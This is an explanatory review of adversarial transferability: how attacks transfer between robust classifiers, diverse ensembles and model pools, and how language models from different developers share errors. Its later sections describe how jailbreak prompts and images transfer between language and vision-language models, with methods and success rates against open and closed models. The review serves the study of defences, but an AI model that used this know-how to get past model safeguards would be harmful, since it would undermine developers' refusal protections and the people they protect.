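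A smaller experiment used a model that answers questions about pictures. The researchers changed only its visual encoder, the part that turns a picture into numbers for the language model. Attacks made on the ordinary encoder, CLIP, almost never worked on three adversarially trained versions of it. Attacks made on one robust version fooled another 6.0% to 11.8% of the time, compared with 12.8% to 13.8% for direct attacks. In this experiment, the robust models share most of their remaining weakness, but they also share much of their training history and everything after the encoder.

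### Who gains from the trade

For someone who runs a single classifier, adversarial training is usually worth using if lower accuracy on normal images is acceptable. Direct attacks at a perturbation size of 4/255 succeeded about 30% of the time instead of almost always. Even attacks crafted on a different robust model rarely succeed at that size, and the best transfer attack was less successful than it is against ordinary classifiers.

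The benefit is smaller for someone who installs a second robust model to catch the first one's errors. Under direct attack, the second model fails less often than an ordinary one would, but its remaining failures are more likely to coincide with the first model's. Publishing a robust model also gives attackers a better source for attacks on other people's robust models than publishing an ordinary one would. The risk is greatest when attackers can make larger changes than the models were trained to resist. At a perturbation size of 16/255, PGD attacks built on one of the four robust classifiers succeeded against another 37.2% of the time.

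An ordinary and a robust model might make a better pair than two robust ones, since attacks made on the ordinary ResNet-50 hardly ever fooled the robust one. But an attacker could start from the robust model instead, or look for one change that fools both, and the ordinary model has little resistance to either attack. Neither weight decay nor adversarial training pushes two models to fail on different inputs, so designers who want that have to train for it directly, for example by penalising the members of an ensemble for having similar gradients.

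## Ensembles and model pools built to differ

Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether averaging the outputs of an ensemble cancels out its models' weaknesses, as it might if each model had different ones. They trained twelve maxout networks on MNIST that differed only in the random seed. When they altered test digits by 0.25 per pixel to fool the whole ensemble, it got 91.1% of them wrong. When they used only one of the twelve networks to design the changes, the ensemble still got 87.9% wrong.

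A direct attack of the same size on a single maxout network caused 89.4% errors, so averaging gave almost no protection. An attacker also gained little from knowing the other eleven networks. But all twelve had learned from the same digits, and nothing in their training encouraged them to differ. Later researchers changed the training to reward ensemble members for differing.

Diversity can help a lot against an attacker who prepares changes on a substitute model, or on one member of the ensemble, and relies on transfer, but much less against an attacker who knows every member and can search for a change that fools them all.

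### What disagreement costs

In 1995 Krogh and Vedelsby published an identity that relates an ensemble's error to the errors of its members. Take one input with correct score y, let f₁ to f_K be the members' scores, and let f̄ be their average. Each member's error f_k − y is the sum of f_k − f̄ and f̄ − y. Squaring this and averaging over the members gives

average of (f_k − y)² = (f̄ − y)² + average of (f_k − f̄)².

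The cross term is zero because the members' deviations from their own average sum to zero. The ensemble's squared error is therefore the average squared error of its members minus their spread.

People usually cite this as a reason to want diversity, because more spread improves an ensemble if its members stay equally good. But no ensemble can do better on average than the best possible predictor, so once an ensemble is close to that limit, more spread requires worse members. For example, if one of two members predicts 0.5 above their average and the other 0.5 below, their mean squared error is 0.25 higher than the ensemble's.

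The identity holds for each input separately, including altered ones. Designers want little spread on ordinary inputs and a lot on altered ones, and the data determine how far they can achieve both.

In the two-cloud example, a classifier trained on 784 inputs has a cosine similarity of about 0.89 with the true direction μ, which is an angle of 27°. Two such classifiers can be at most 53° apart. In general, two weight vectors that each have cosine c with μ have a cosine of at least 2c² − 1 with each other, which is 0.6 here. Classifiers trained on separate samples already have a cosine of 0.8 with each other, so training them to differ could lower it only to 0.6 without reducing accuracy. An attack of length 4 on one classifier would then make the other wrong 73% of the time instead of 92%.

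Larger ensembles have even less room, because many vectors cannot all point away from each other. The average cosine between k such classifiers is at least

c² − (1 − c²)/(k − 1),

or 0.75 for five of them.

An attacker who knows both members of the most diverse pair can do better by stepping along the average of their weight vectors. The two vectors lie on opposite sides of μ, so their average points exactly along μ. A step of length 4 in that direction makes each member wrong 96% of the time. The ensemble is the best possible rule for ordinary inputs, with 97.7% accuracy, but the same step makes it wrong 97.7% of the time.

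Suppose instead that k classifiers have perpendicular weight vectors of length 1, and that an input lies at distance r from each of their boundaries. The attacker adds the k weight vectors and steps in the opposite direction to the sum. The sum has length √k and a cosine of 1/√k with each weight vector, so a step of length √k × r crosses every boundary. Fooling three perpendicular classifiers takes a step only 1.7 times as long as fooling one, and fooling a hundred takes a step ten times as long. If three classifiers decide by majority vote, the attacker only has to fool two of them, which takes a step of 1.4 × r.

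Lower accuracy can cancel even this modest gain. The squared cosines between μ and a set of perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1, so three perpendicular classifiers in the two-cloud example can average at most 88% accuracy. If all three are equally accurate, a typical input lies 2/√3 from each boundary, compared with 2 for the best single classifier. Crossing all three boundaries takes a step √3 times as long as crossing one, so the attacker needs a step of length 2, the same as for the best single classifier.

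Models can be made to differ without losing accuracy only in directions that the data leave undetermined. The digit classifiers w + ku and w − ku get their opposite weaknesses from such a direction, u, but their weights average to w. An attacker who knows both classifiers can ignore u and step against w, which lowers both scores on a 7. Diversity along u therefore protects against the prepared attack but doesn't reduce the weakness that the two classifiers share.

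### Disagreeing about the wrong answers

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by encouraging ensemble members to disagree only about the wrong labels. A network that recognises a dog might give "dog" a probability of 0.7 and divide the remaining 0.3 among other labels. They reasoned that if each member divides the 0.3 among different labels, an attack that pushes one member towards "cat" may not push the others the same way.

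Their method, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), takes each member's probabilities for the wrong labels and scales them to a vector of length 1. It then computes the squared volume V that these vectors span, which is 1 when they are perpendicular and 0 when two of them coincide. Training minimises

the sum of the members' losses − α × H − β × log V,

where H is the entropy of the ensemble's averaged prediction and is higher when the probability is more spread out. Pang and colleagues prove that the volume term has no effect on the best solution without the entropy term, because each member would then put all its probability on the correct label. With both terms, three networks classifying ten kinds of object should each divide their leftover probability among three wrong labels of their own.

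On CIFAR-10, the three members' error rates rose from 8.3–8.7% to 9.3–9.9%, while the ensemble's fell from 6.8% to 6.6%. Krogh and Vedelsby's identity would suggest this pattern, although the identity concerns squared error. The claimed gain in robustness was much larger. Under a PGD attack that could change each pixel value by 0.01, the ensemble's accuracy rose from 23.4% to 48.4%.

The entropy term alone raised accuracy to 43.2%, so most of that gain did not depend on the volume term. Pang and colleagues point out that the entropy term also makes the members more diverse, because it lets them divide their leftover probability differently.

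The gain disappeared under stronger attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Madry attacked the networks that Pang and colleagues had released, with the same limit of 0.01. The original attack had used ten steps, each a tenth of the limit, which is rarely enough to find the most damaging change, so they strengthened the attack in stages.

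| Attack on the ADP ensemble | Accuracy remaining |
|---|---|
| Original attack | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per picture | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining pictures | 5% |
| The different attack, repeated | 0% |

The other attack starts from a heavily altered picture that the ensemble already misclassifies, then moves along the decision boundary towards the original. It helps when PGD gets stuck close to its starting point.

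One warning sign in the original results was that the PGD attack did slightly better when it started from the unaltered picture than from a random point nearby, which is unusual. With the random start, an adversarially trained model beat ADP by 32.8% to 30.4%. The re-evaluation cited an apparent ADP lead of 30.4% to 27.8% as suspicious, but the 27.8% came from the attack without the random start.

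*On Adaptive Attacks* also tested an ensemble called EMPIR, whose three networks store their weights and intermediate results at different levels of numerical precision and decide by majority vote. The attackers averaged the three networks' probabilities and ran PGD on the average for 100 steps. This reduced accuracy to 1.5% with changes of 0.031 per pixel value, although the original evaluation had reported 13.5% with larger changes of 0.1.

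These attackers knew every member, so their success does not show that attacks transfer easily between members. Pang and colleagues had tested transfer separately and found that ADP reduced it substantially. Both results can be true because, as with perpendicular classifiers, an attacker who can see all the members may find a change that fools them all, even if attacks designed for one member usually fail on the rest.

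### Training against shared gradients

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, set out to stop only prepared attacks. Their gradient alignment loss (GAL) penalises members whose input gradients point in similar directions. If gₐ is the input gradient of member a, the penalty is

GAL = log of the sum of exp(cos(gₐ, g_b)) over all pairs of members.

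The gradient alignment loss (GAL) is a smooth approximation of the largest cosine between any two members' gradients. Training minimises the average loss plus λ × GAL, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With five members, the average pairwise cosine cannot fall below −0.25, so the gradients cannot all point in opposite directions.

In their tests on CIFAR-10, the attacker knew the target's design and training data but not its weights, and prepared each attack on a separate ensemble of five networks. With changes of 0.03 per pixel value, the most successful of five attacks left an ordinary ensemble with 8.6% accuracy and the GAL ensemble with 50.0%. With changes of 0.09, the ordinary ensemble had 3.2% accuracy and the GAL ensemble 11.7%. On normal pictures, the GAL ensemble was less accurate than the ordinary one, at 84.0% compared with 88.9%.

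Diversity therefore protected against small prepared attacks, but an older defence, training on adversarial examples made on other models, did better on its own. It kept 66.5% accuracy under the strongest of the small attacks and 87.9% on normal pictures. Combining the two defences raised accuracy under that attack to 74.1%.

GAL measures gradients only at the unaltered picture, which is a weakness. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, found an average cosine of about 0.006 between the gradients of ordinary ImageNet networks that they attacked together. Attacks prepared on those networks still succeeded 31% to 35% of the time against defended networks that the attacker had not used. The perturbation limit was fairly large, at 16/255, but the result is further evidence that nearly perpendicular gradients at one point do not guarantee separate weaknesses.

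*TRS* (2021) adds a term for smoothness to deal with this problem. Suppose a network's input gradient g changes by at most β per unit of distance. A step δ of length η then raises its loss by at most

g·δ + βη²/2.

If the step follows another member's gradient and the two gradients are perpendicular, g·δ is zero and only the second part remains. Without a limit on β, the gradient could change sharply close to the original picture, and the attack could still succeed. The loss in *TRS* therefore penalises both similar gradients and a lack of smoothness in every pair of members.

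*DVERGE* (2020) works on non-robust features instead of gradients. *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023) writes out its training loss. The method takes two training pictures, say a frog and a horse, and alters the frog slightly until an inner layer of one member responds to it as it does to the horse. The other members then learn to label the altered picture "frog". Each member minimises

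the sum, over all other members j, of its loss on pictures altered using j, with the labels of what the pictures visibly show.

Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on the opposite labels so that it learned from the fragile patterns, whereas DVERGE trains each member to ignore the patterns that mislead the others. In the two-pixel example, one pixel is a weak but robust clue and the other is nearly perfect but fragile. Only one member could keep relying on the fragile pixel, and a second would have to use the robust one, which identifies just 84% of the digits. Real images contain many more fragile patterns, so members can divide them up and lose less accuracy, but they still lose some by ignoring patterns that would help them classify images.

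### Why smoother models share more

The methods above try to make members differ, but a common way of making each member more robust can make them more alike. In *LOTOS*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024) limited how much each layer of a network can stretch its input, which also limits how fast the network's output can change as its input changes. In groups of three ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, stricter limits made each network more robust but also made attacks transfer more often between the networks.

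They support this with an inequality. If moving an input by one unit of distance can change either model's loss by at most L, an attack of length η can change each model's average loss by at most Lη. The gap between the two average losses is therefore at most 2Lη larger on attacked inputs than on ordinary ones. A smaller L lowers this limit, so the losses must be more alike.

The inequality does not prove that attacks transfer more often, because the two losses could also be close when the attack fails on both models. The experimental result may also partly reflect how Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues count transfer, since they include only pictures on which the attack fooled the source model. As the source becomes more robust, those pictures are increasingly ones that are hard for any model to classify, so the transfer rate can rise while the total number of successful attacks falls.

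*TRS* encourages smoothness to reduce transfer, while *LOTOS* finds that smoothness increases transfer, but the two papers use the word differently. *TRS* limits curvature, or how fast the gradient changes, and *LOTOS* limits how steep the function is. A steep linear classifier is smooth in the first sense, because it has no curvature, but not in the second.

To counteract the extra transfer, the LOTOS method makes corresponding layers of different members sensitive to different directions. It finds the input directions that one member's layer stretches most and feeds them into the same layer of another member. The training loss increases if that second layer's output is longer than a set limit. LOTOS improved the accuracy of ResNet-18 ensembles on CIFAR-10 under prepared attacks by 6 percentage points, and by 10.7 points when combined with earlier methods.

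The penalty has a clear meaning in the first layer, where every member receives the same pixels. In later layers, the method may partly reward arbitrary differences, because each network arranges its hidden units in its own way. Two networks that compute the same function could reduce the penalty just by arranging their units differently, and they would still share the same weaknesses.

Transfer is sometimes useful, as in machine unlearning, which aims to make a trained network behave as if it had never seen certain examples. The method in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) fine-tunes the network on adversarial versions of those examples. It works better when such adversarial versions also fool a network trained from scratch without the original examples, so the extra transfer between smooth models helps this method.

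### Comparing the methods under one attack

*Learning from Peers* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined several of these methods with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and tested them all against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 0.031, three times the limit at which ADP alone had fallen to 0% accuracy.

| Method, with adversarial training | Accuracy on normal pictures | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
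|---|---|---|
| GAL | 79.6% | 34.7% |
| ADP | 84.2% | 36.1% |
| TRS | 80.4% | 39.1% |
| DVERGE | 85.4% | 44.3% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 85.7% | 51.8% |

ADP's improvement from 0% to 36.1% under a larger change suggests that adversarial training accounts for most of the robustness. The comparison does not show how much the diversity terms add, because it includes no ensemble with adversarial training alone. The training setups also differed. GAL, ADP and TRS used one optimiser for all members, while DVERGE and the new method used a separate optimiser for each member and a different training schedule.

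The best method in the table does not reward members for differing. Li and colleagues noticed that when two of three members disagree about a picture, the third has the deciding influence. Their method penalises the third member for changing its output between the normal and the altered picture, and multiplies the penalty by

exp(μ × |p₁ − p₂|),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the other two members give the correct label, and μ is a constant that they set to 5 for the best robust result. If the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the penalty is about 55 times as large as when they are equal. A similar penalty covers errors on normal pictures. The members therefore learn to make up for each other's mistakes.

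Adding these penalties to the older methods raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 44.2% for GAL, 43.0% for ADP and 45.7% for TRS. This suggests that how the members work together matters as much as how different they are, although the gains could also come from each member becoming more robust individually.

*AdROD* (2026) generates object detectors for self-driving cars and penalises correlation between their weights, but this did not stop attacks from transferring between them. It therefore also gives each detector its own way of transforming the input image and trains the detector on images transformed that way. This lowered the attack's success rate by a further 26.3 percentage points on average. Stronger transformations distort the image more, so the designers had to balance protection against accuracy on normal scenes. An attacker who learns a detector's transformation can include it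 in the attack, so some of the protection may depend on secrecy.

*CEAR* (2026) combines diverse members with certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no change to the input within a given distance alters the answer. Unlike the evaluation of ADP, this guarantee does not depend on whether the evaluators found the best attack. *CEAR* also measures transfer by attacking one member at a time and testing the others, but only the guarantee covers an attacker who knows all the members. When combining the members, weights optimised for the ensemble worked better than fixed weights against small changes but worse against larger ones.

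### Attackers can use ensembles too

Diversity also helps the attacker. A change that fools many different models is more likely to exploit something they have in common, and so to fool a model the attacker has never seen.

In the two-cloud example, two classifiers trained on 50 inputs each have a cosine similarity of only 0.20. If the attacker averages the weights of several such classifiers, the noise from their samples partly cancels. The average of four has a cosine similarity of 0.32 with a new classifier, and the average of twenty has 0.41. Averaging more classifiers can't raise it above 0.45, because the attacker doesn't know the new classifier's own noise.

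Yang and colleagues found the same pattern with ImageNet networks. Attacks prepared on four networks fooled eight other models 72.6% of the time on average, and this rose to 93.2% when the attacks were prepared on twenty networks. Success against one of the eight, a vision transformer, rose from 54.7% to 85.5%, even though all twenty networks were convolutional. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 16/255 of its range, which is large enough that some of their success may come from general damage to the picture.

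Using all twenty networks at every step takes five times as much computation as using four. Yang and colleagues instead chose four of the twenty at random for each step, which raised the success rate to 88.4% with the same amount of computation as the original attack. A defender who publishes a varied collection of models may therefore help attackers build better attacks on other people's models.

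### Switching models after an attack

A defender can also keep a pool of accurate models, use one at a time, and switch when an attack appears. Hsu and colleagues call this reactive robustness. Unlike with averaging, the attacker may not know which model will receive the altered input. The defender can also switch without waiting to train a new model.

The main experiments use small decision trees, which classify an input through a short series of yes-or-no questions. These trees are easy to read but easy to fool, because changing the answer to one or two questions can send an input down a different branch. Switching to another tree can still help, because the trees that disagreed most with the attacked tree on ordinary data generally withstood the attack better.

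The accuracy reported for a pool is that of whichever selected tree does best on the altered inputs, and a defender may not be able to achieve it. The defender would have to notice the attack and find out which tree resists it, which requires some altered inputs with correct labels. Adding trees to the pool also cannot lower the reported accuracy, because the previous best tree is still in the pool.

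A defender who reveals a larger pool of models also reveals more about the training data. Hsu and colleagues trained decision trees on 100 records and gave up to 200 of the trees to a program that tries to reconstruct those records. The reconstruction became more accurate as the program received more trees, especially when the trees were very different from each other, because similar trees mostly repeat the same information. Small neural networks showed a similar trade-off.

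They also derive a bound for someone who averages m models chosen at random from a pool of N. Let p be the true probability of a label for some input, μ the average prediction of the whole pool, and σ² the variance of the predictions. The expected gap between p and the average of the m models is at most

√((p − μ)² + σ²(N − m)/((N − 1)m)).

For a pool of 1,000 models that is right on average and has σ = 0.3, this limit falls from 0.30 for one model to 0.09 for ten and 0.03 for a hundred. The limit applies to what an outsider can learn about the data distribution. It does not cover the separate risk that an outsider learns whether a particular person's record was in the training set.

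The trade-off between robustness and privacy differs by dataset. For each point that reconstruction error fell, the pool gained about two points of accuracy under attack when predicting re-arrest and about one when predicting loan repayment. Hsu and colleagues suggest keeping the full pool private and releasing only a few representative models.

An attacker who has similar data may be able to recover the pool even if it is kept secret. Hsu and colleagues prove that if K of n training examples change, every model that was within ε of the best on the old data is within ε + 2K/n of the best on the new data. When they modified 6% of the data in their tests, more than 80% of the trees remained.

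The bound is useless for two separate samples, because K then equals n. But the same proof shows that if every tree's error rate differs by at most d between the two samples, a tree within ε of the best on one sample is within ε + 2d of the best on the other. For small trees and large samples, generalisation keeps d small, so the two pools of good trees are nearly the same, even if the two people choose very different trees from them. An attacker could list much the same trees from their own data and prepare for all of them.

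Hsu and colleagues argue that attacking many different trees at once is difficult because it takes a lot of computing and a change that fools every tree may not exist. The second reason is stronger for trees than for linear classifiers. When linear classifiers are all accurate, they usually share a direction of attack, the difference between the class averages that Tramèr and colleagues used on digits, and an attacker can take a slightly longer step along it to try to fool them all. An attacker who can change only a few yes-or-no answers cannot do this.

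An attacker who can try several times can use different changes to fool different models in the pool. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compared three pools of MNIST classifiers. The models in the first differed only in their starting weights, those in the second also differed in training data and methods, and those in the third differed in architecture as well. The pool with varied architectures took the most distinct attacks to break.

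## Language models from different developers

In the experiment with two halves of MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues knew exactly which digits each network had learned from. Outsiders rarely know what text a language model has learned from. Developers take much of their training text from the same public web, so their training sets overlap heavily, and many models also learn from each other's outputs. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained versions of two other developers' models, Qwen and Llama, on the outputs of its own R1 model. Other people have trained open models from five developers on text attributed to Anthropic's Claude.

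When two language models fail on the same input, similar generalisation is only one possible reason. Both may have learned the same mistake from the same web pages, or one may have learned it from the other's output. These other causes could matter a great deal, because attacks transferred far more often between MNIST networks trained on the same digits than between those trained on different digits.

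### When two models are both wrong

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. It uses published answers from two leaderboards, Stanford's Helm and one run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models.

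| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | Same wrong answer, random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Almost every pair agreed more often than random guessing would predict. On the Hugging Face questions, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same developer and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. With these factors held fixed, more accurate models still shared more of their wrong answers. In the regression, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree an estimated 5 points more often on the Hugging Face questions and about 13 points more often on Helm.

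Two models on Helm, one from Google and one from a company called Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two models. Different names and developers are therefore weak evidence that two models are independent.

The rise with accuracy suggests that models that generalise better also fail more alike, but it is weaker evidence for the 2014 argument than it looks, because random guessing is a poor baseline. Some wrong options are much more tempting than others. Suppose one of three wrong options attracts three-quarters of all wrong answers and the other two split the rest. Two models that choose independently in these proportions pick the same wrong option with probability 0.75² + 2 × 0.125², or 59%, which is practically the Helm average.

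Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong options are closer to the truth than others, and that better models may tend to pick them. The cause of a shared error may therefore lie partly in the question. The error is still harmful, because anyone who asks a second model for confirmation gets the same wrong answer.

Faulty answer keys could make agreement on wrong answers rise with accuracy even if the models' real mistakes were unrelated. Suppose 2% of four-option questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, and the models' real mistakes are random and independent. Two models that each answer 30% of questions incorrectly would then give the same answer on 38% of the questions where both are marked wrong. For two models that each answer only 5% incorrectly, the figure would be 87%, because they would make so few real mistakes in common that most of their shared "errors" would be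 correct answers to questions with faulty keys.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs fitted 30 jobs, a task without an answer key. They compared the ratings with human ones and again found that the models' errors were correlated, and that the correlation rose with accuracy. This is only a partial check, because an unusual human rating, like a mistake in an answer key, shifts every model's apparent error in the same direction.

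The practical effects are the same whichever explanation is right. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, but the rest gained little from applying to firms with different models. Similarly, a model that grades other models' work accepts any wrong answer it would have given itself.

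### Which pairs fail together?

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou use a stricter baseline. They had 38 models answer questions from ten benchmarks, five times each. For each pair of models, they used the wrong answers of the other 36 to estimate how often the pair's wrong answers would match by chance. A tempting wrong option or an error in the answer key raises this baseline along with the pair's own agreement, so neither can easily make one pair look unusually similar.

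They then tried to predict which pairs would share wrong answers from the way the models write. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts and used a file-compression program to compare them. If C(x) is the compressed length of an answer x, and xy is two answers joined together, their distance is

(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)).

The distance is small when one answer helps the program compress the other, for example when they share phrases or structure. Tieman and Markou recalculated the distance after shuffling the characters within each answer, then subtracted the part that was predictable from the shuffled versions. This removes most of the effect of answer length and character frequency.

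Pairs of models that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, with the models' accuracy and the similarity of their answers' meaning held fixed. The average rank correlation was −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12), a modest effect equivalent to about 5% of the variation in ranks. The correlation fell by about half when the researchers used better measures of meaning. Versions of the analysis that removed each model's general tendencies gave stronger correlations, between −0.25 and −0.34, which did not weaken in the same way. Differences in meaning alone predicted almost none of the variation in how many wrong answers a pair shared.

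The researchers also used the measure to choose groups of five models, and compared them with other groups of similar accuracy. Under majority vote, the chosen groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of 12.7, and 72.4 correct ones instead of 71.6, so diversity helped a little. Requiring four of the five models to agree mostly increased the number of unanswered questions.

Tieman and Markou suggest that the benefit is small partly because the models differ so little. Their baseline cannot test this because it compares each pair with the other models in the study. It can identify pairs that are unusually alike, but if all 38 models made the same mistakes, the baseline would rise to match.

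### Forecasts of real events

Forecasting questions largely avoid faulty answer keys, because the correct answer is what actually happened. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models from different developers (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) for probabilities on 568 already settled questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it was 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

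Spiro concludes that consulting all three models is barely better than consulting one, and contrasts the result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But this way of measuring error produces high correlations almost automatically. Imagine two people who pick every probability at random between 0 and 1, without reading the question or talking to each other. If half of the events happen, the outcome has a variance of 1/4 and each person's random forecast has a variance of 1/12. The outcome is part of both errors, so their correlation is

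(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75.

The three models forecast much better than that, so 0.75 is not the right baseline. Even so, a correlation of 0.77 alone cannot show that they forecast in similar ways. Calculating the correlation separately for events that happened and events that did not would remove the effect of the shared outcome.

The direction of the errors is better evidence. All three models overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. They were worst on technology questions, where they were 25 points too high. Human forecasters on Metaculus were also worst on technology questions before ChatGPT came out. Across five topics, the models' average bias correlated at 0.87 with the earlier human bias. Five topics are very few, but the pattern fits Spiro's suggestion that the models learned these biases from human writing. If so, a new model trained on a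 completely separate sample of the web would probably have them too, as the 2014 argument predicts. Similar training on human feedback could also contribute.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) reports an exception to the pattern that better models fail more alike. In the study, 47 people compared ten chatbots' answers to 62 questions with an expert's reference answers. For the eight lowest-scoring chatbots, scores rose and fell together across questions, with an average correlation of 0.90. For the two best, Claude and Gemini, the correlation was only 0.12. This is weak evidence of independent mistakes, because the raters judged how closely each answer followed a single reference, so a correct answer that took another approach could score badly.

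### Prompts that work on several models

Developers train their models to refuse certain harmful requests, but attackers can look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply anyway. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tried 10,329 such prompts on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with ten responses to each. An automated judge scored every response from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it was.

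The study defines a prompt's strength on the source model as the average of its ten scores on that model. A prompt succeeds on the target model if at least one of its ten scores there is 0.5 or higher. The study measures transfer as the chance that a prompt that succeeds on the target is stronger on the source than one that fails on the target. This chance is 50% if strength on the source does not help predict success on the target.

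They compared the models' internal representations by counting shared nearest neighbours, using 10,000 harmless prompts and the 100 nearest neighbours of each. The evidence of convergence is strongest for this kind of similarity.

No pair of very similar models showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer, perhaps because certain prompts work on almost any model. Similarity and transfer appeared more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six models were that large, and three were versions of the same Llama model. The researchers also chose the layer at which similarity best predicted transfer, which makes the relationship look somewhat stronger than it would in a new test.

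This correlation could arise because models from one family share training data, so Angell and colleagues changed the similarity directly. They took three pairs of models from different families and trained one model in each pair (the student) on the other's (the teacher's) answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They also included the student's own refusals of harmful requests, because further training can weaken a model's safety training. The training data contained none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests or jailbreaks.

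The students' representations became more like their teachers', with similarity rising from 0.28 to 0.42 in one pair. Prompts that were strong on the student then worked better on the teacher in all three pairs, and so did new prompts made for the trained student.

This is the best evidence that agreement on ordinary inputs leads to shared weaknesses. When the researchers increased the models' agreement on harmless prompts, the models' failures on harmful prompts became more alike. The experiment doesn't show that generalisation creates the agreement, because the student was copying the other model's answers. Nor does it show that the internal representations are the cause, because the training also changed everything else about the student's behaviour. For instance, if the student became harder to jailbreak, the prompts that still worked on it would be unusually effective and would probably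 work better on any target. Training another student in the same way on a third model's answers would help to rule this out.

Linearity also explains less for language models than for image models, because an attacker cannot make a tiny change to every part of a text, as they can with the pixels of an image. Attacks on text still transfer between models, which suggests that the models interpret language in some similar ways, as well as responding almost linearly to small changes.

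### Images that worked on only one model

Many language models also accept pictures. In a common design, a vision encoder turns the picture into numbers, and a connector translates those numbers into a form the language model can use. Text jailbreaks and attacks on image classifiers both transfer between models, so one might expect the same altered image to work on several of these models too.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, made images that would get a model to comply with many different harmful requests, and tested whether those images also worked on other models. They used more than 40 open models. Every image worked on the model used to make it, but hardly any worked on another, even when the two had the same vision encoder or the same language model. Making an image that worked on eight models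 at once was no harder than making one for a single model, but that image still didn't work on models outside the eight.

Transfer appeared only between nearly identical models. When two models started from the same weights and one received some extra training data, an image made on the first raised the second's harmfulness score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the first model. Images also lost their effect as the attacked model continued training. An attacker with access to eight models closely related to the target could achieve nearly full success, except when the target had gone through a different sequence of training stages.

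*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* attributes the failures to the connector. Suppose two networks compute the same function, but the second stores its representations rotated by Q. If the first network's score is w·φ(x), where φ(x) is its representation of the input, then adding δ to its representation changes the score by w·δ. Adding the same δ to the second network's representation changes its score by w·Qδ. The worst δ for the first network points along w, so the fraction of its effect that carries over is

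cos(w, Qw).

For a random rotation of 4,096 numbers, this is typically about 0.01 in magnitude and is equally likely to be positive or negative. The paper suggests that a picture affects the language model much like such an internal change, because each connector translates pictures differently.

Several experiments fit this explanation. Text attacks made on two vision-language models worked on others from the same collection, with success rates from 0% to 100%. Changes to the numbers that a language model receives in place of ordinary words transferred between versions of one Llama model that had received different further training, but not between separately developed models. The Llama versions had nearly parallel representations, with a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for separately developed models. Attacks also transferred when the researchers altered the connector's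 output directly, bypassing the vision encoder and the connector.

But the proof doesn't fully cover pictures. A picture is an input to the whole model, so if two models computed the same function of pictures and text, every altered picture would affect both equally, whatever their connectors did. The failures therefore show that these models compute different functions on altered pictures, even though they respond similarly to ordinary ones. The linear digit classifiers likewise agreed more on typical inputs than on others. The connector may explain where the models diverge.

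Later work has found image attacks that do transfer. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reports success rates above 90% against GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-4.5, closed models from OpenAI, with images altered using other models. It also reports that models trained to reason at length were no more resistant to these images than their ordinary counterparts, perhaps because both kinds use the same vision components and the reasoning happens only in text.

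These images change how a model interprets a picture, whereas the jailbreak images of Schaeffer and colleagues have to make a model answer a wide range of requests it would normally refuse. This difference in aim may explain much of the contrast.

*PHANTOM* (2026) tested fifteen models, six of them closed, against one fixed set of attacks that combine images and text. One kind of attack succeeded fairly consistently, between 30% and 50% of the time. Another worked very well on a few open models and unreliably on the rest. A third was especially effective against two models but less so against the open ones. Whether image attacks transfer therefore depends heavily on the kind of attack, and the failures of 2024 involved only one demanding kind.

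### How many attacks break a whole pool?

Transfer rates describe pairs of models, but an attacker may want to break as many models as possible with a few inputs. Suppose a pool of eight models consists of two groups of four, and any attack on one member of a group breaks the whole group. An attack transfers to three of the other seven models, or 43%, and two attacks break all eight models. Now suppose instead that every attack breaks three weak models, while each of the other five breaks only under an attack made for it. The average transfer rate is similar, at 38%, but breaking all eight models takes five attacks.

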